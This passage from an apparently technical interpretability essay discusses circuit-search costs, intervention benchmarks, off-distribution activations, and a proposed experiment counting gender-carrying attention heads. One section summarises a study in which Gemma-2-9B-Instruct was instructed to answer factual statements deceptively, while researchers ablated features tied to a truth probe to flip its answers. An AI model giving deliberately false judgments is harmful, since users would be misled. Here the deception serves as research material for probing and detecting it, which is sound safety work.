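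Misranking affects cost because a search returns the smallest circuit whose score passes a threshold. If two circuits of equal size are misranked, the worse one passes at some thresholds where the better one fails. The search may then return the size of the wrong circuit, or add unnecessary connections to the right one until it passes.

Geng and colleagues suspected that the replacement signals were disturbing the components they had kept. For 100 misranked pairs, they restored some of the original signals around the circuits, which corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, including on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough, typically the missing inputs to a single component. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so some corrections may have been due to chance. The test on new prompts also used replaced activations, so it doesn't directly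 measure how the circuit works in the intact model.

### Benchmarks without a known encoding

Other benchmarks use ordinary language models and specify only what an intervention should do. RAVEL, which *MIB* includes, tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of a city, such as its country, without changing its continent or language. Its designers know which answers should change, but not where or how the model encodes these attributes.

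For the country attribute in Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the whole activation vector succeeded in 53% of tests at the best layer, and distributed alignment search in 64%. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) that two new versions of the search reached 78% and 79%. The version that reached 78% adds a small nonlinear network during training only. If the final map is a rotation, the earlier search missed a better rotation. Arad and colleagues still ask for more controls to rule out that the map computes the variable itself.

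On another *MIB* task, two-digit addition, no method exceeded 65% at changing the carried digit. As with the four-digit problems described earlier, the models may have no variable for this digit or may encode it nonlinearly.

Neither RAVEL nor CausalGym measures cost. Arora and colleagues always changed a single direction in CausalGym. *MIB* reports how often an intervention on RAVEL succeeds and does not penalize interventions for using more dimensions.

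Weight-sparse transformers, which researchers train with most weights forced to zero, come closer to providing the missing comparison. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar pretraining loss. Ablating the few nodes in these circuits severely impaired performance, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

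Circuit size changed in the expected direction when training made the networks' wiring sparser. Part of the difference may arise simply because a network with fewer nonzero weights has fewer connections to count. Sparse training also doesn't determine how many carriers a variable has, so a small circuit could still contain two copies of it. A stronger test would compare sparse networks trained to hold one copy of a variable with sparse networks trained to hold several.

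### Activations that no input produces

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and its cost then reflects that state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows how easily this happens. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, and a researcher copies the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), lies outside the disc, about 1.41 from its center. The paper reports such departures from natural activations in real language models with difference-of-means vectors, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search.

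The paper also gives an example of a network with three hidden units. The network answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise. No natural input activates the third unit. Adding the difference between the two class averages to one of the B inputs changes the answer to A, but only because it activates that third unit.

In the same example, this distorts the steering threshold. The third unit turns on at two-thirds of the full vector, so the answer changes there. Without that unit, the answer would change just beyond the full vector, when a unit that natural A inputs also use becomes active. The measured threshold is therefore about a third lower because of a pathway that the network never normally uses.

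Unnatural activations don't always affect the output, because later layers may not respond to the difference. But an edit that is harmless in one context may cause errors in another. In an extended version of the example, the same edit gives A in some contexts and an unintended third answer in others. The paper therefore recommends reporting how far edited activations depart from natural ones and testing each intervention in several contexts.

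The paper also trains interventions to stay closer to natural activations by adding a penalty that pulls each edited activation toward the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a synthetic task, this reduced a measure of the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99%. Alignments trained with the penalty also worked better on classes left out of training. According to the paper, a small distance reduces the risk of activating a silent pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

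### Coherence checks

A simpler precaution is to ignore any effect that comes with malformed output. *Decodability is Not Causality* took this precaution when ablating sets of 16 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model had been told to answer deceptively when judging factual statements, and the paper checked that every output was still "True" or "False".

In the most useful comparison, removing the features most closely aligned with a truth probe took away 13.9% of the activation's length and flipped 6.1% of the answers. Removing features that ranked highly on both this alignment and the answer's sensitivity to them took away 5.7% of the length and flipped 12.1%. Removing random features flipped 0.8%. The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference, because the smaller edit had more effect, and neither does general damage, because all the outputs remained well formed.

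The random control matched the number of features removed, but most sparse autoencoder features are inactive on any given input, so removing 16 at random probably changed the activation very little. A better control would also match the length of the vector removed.

The coherence check is also limited, because a one-word answer can be well formed even if the model no longer judges the statement normally. In one test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flipped answers went from "True" to "False". A general bias toward "False" could produce this pattern and still pass the check. Ablating more features did not always flip more answers. The share of flipped answers peaked at 31% with 96 features removed and fell to 10% with 126, so a researcher who tried only the largest set would have underestimated the effect of a smaller one.

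### An experiment on one concept

None of this work compares the difficulty of an intervention across networks known to have different numbers of carriers. An experiment to determine whether a language model has one carrier for a binary concept or several should include that comparison. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) lists other evidence that should support a claim about a minimal circuit, including tests of necessity and sufficiency, tests on new data, comparisons with chance, and stability across random seeds.

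For example, a researcher chooses ten attention heads that seem to bring the gender of the name in "Jane walked because" to the last token, and asks how many of them are carriers there. The researcher can leave each head's output as it was in the normal run or replace it with a neutral value halfway between the head's outputs for Jane and John. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, few enough to test them all.

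The same runs measure both costs, because removing gender from three of the ten heads by setting them to neutral gives the same result as starting with all ten at neutral and restoring seven. The behavior counts as present if the model keeps at least half of its normal preference for the right pronoun, measured in logits. The cost to remove is the smallest number of neutral heads that brings the preference below half, and the cost to produce is the smallest number of restored heads that brings it back to half or more. A second set of runs lets the untouched heads recompute their outputs. If removal then requires setting more heads to neutral, some of the untouched heads are compensating for the loss.

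A second family of interventions changes one direction in the residual stream after the last of the ten heads. If removing the preference requires changing several heads but only one direction, the heads probably each carry the preference and write it to a shared direction. The researcher should try both the difference between the average activations and a direction trained to change the pronoun.

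Several controls are needed:

- **Random edits.** For each successful edit, the researcher changes the same number of other heads in the same layers, by vectors of the same length but in random directions. If these work equally well, the heads are not special. (Gong and colleagues matched their controls for damage in a similar way.)
- **A randomly initialized model.** This model has no pronoun preference to remove, but it can test the trained direction. If training finds an equally effective direction there, success in the real model is weak evidence about its encoding.
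- **Planted networks.** The researcher trains small transformers that hold gender in one head, in four heads with a full copy each, or in four heads with a quarter of the signal each. InterpBench's training method could be adapted for this. Whoever measures the costs should not know which network is which.
- **New inputs.** The researcher chooses the heads, directions and thresholds with one set of names and verbs and reports results on another.
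- **Natural and coherent states.** "He" and "she" should keep most of their normal combined probability. The researcher should also repeat the test with neutral values taken from names such as "Alex", since the midpoint between Jane and John may be a state that no name produces.

We can also use the planted networks to estimate the probabilities we assumed in the earlier argument about evidence. Suppose the procedure reports a single carrier for 18 of 20 networks that have one, and for 3 of 20 networks that have four copies. A report of a single carrier is then 6 times as likely from a network with one carrier as from a network with four copies (0.90 versus 0.15). This ratio applies to a pretrained model only if the procedure works about as well there, which is uncertain because small planted networks are simpler.

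The expected costs match those of the four toy networks, and the third column adds what restoring a single carrier should do.

| Cost to remove | Cost to produce | Preference when one carrier is restored | Favored encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Nearly all | One carrier |
| 4 | 1 | Nearly all, for any of the four | Four full copies |
| 3 | 2 | About a quarter, for any of the four | Four equal portions that add up |
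| 1 | 4 | Little or none | Four portions, all of them necessary |

Other results would leave the question open. If the preference survives when all ten heads are set to neutral, something outside the list also carries it. Intervention difficulty can't support a conclusion about encoding if random edits work just as well, if the procedure mislabels the planted networks, or if the answer changes with new names or a different neutral value.

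The number of heads can also be misleading when carriers contribute unequally. Suppose four heads contribute 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of the preference. Removing the behavior requires intervening on two heads, and so does producing it, the same as for three carriers that each contribute a third. Restoring each head separately distinguishes the two cases.

Even clear evidence of a single carrier would apply only to the last token, so the researcher would have to repeat the experiment at earlier positions before concluding that the model encodes gender only once.
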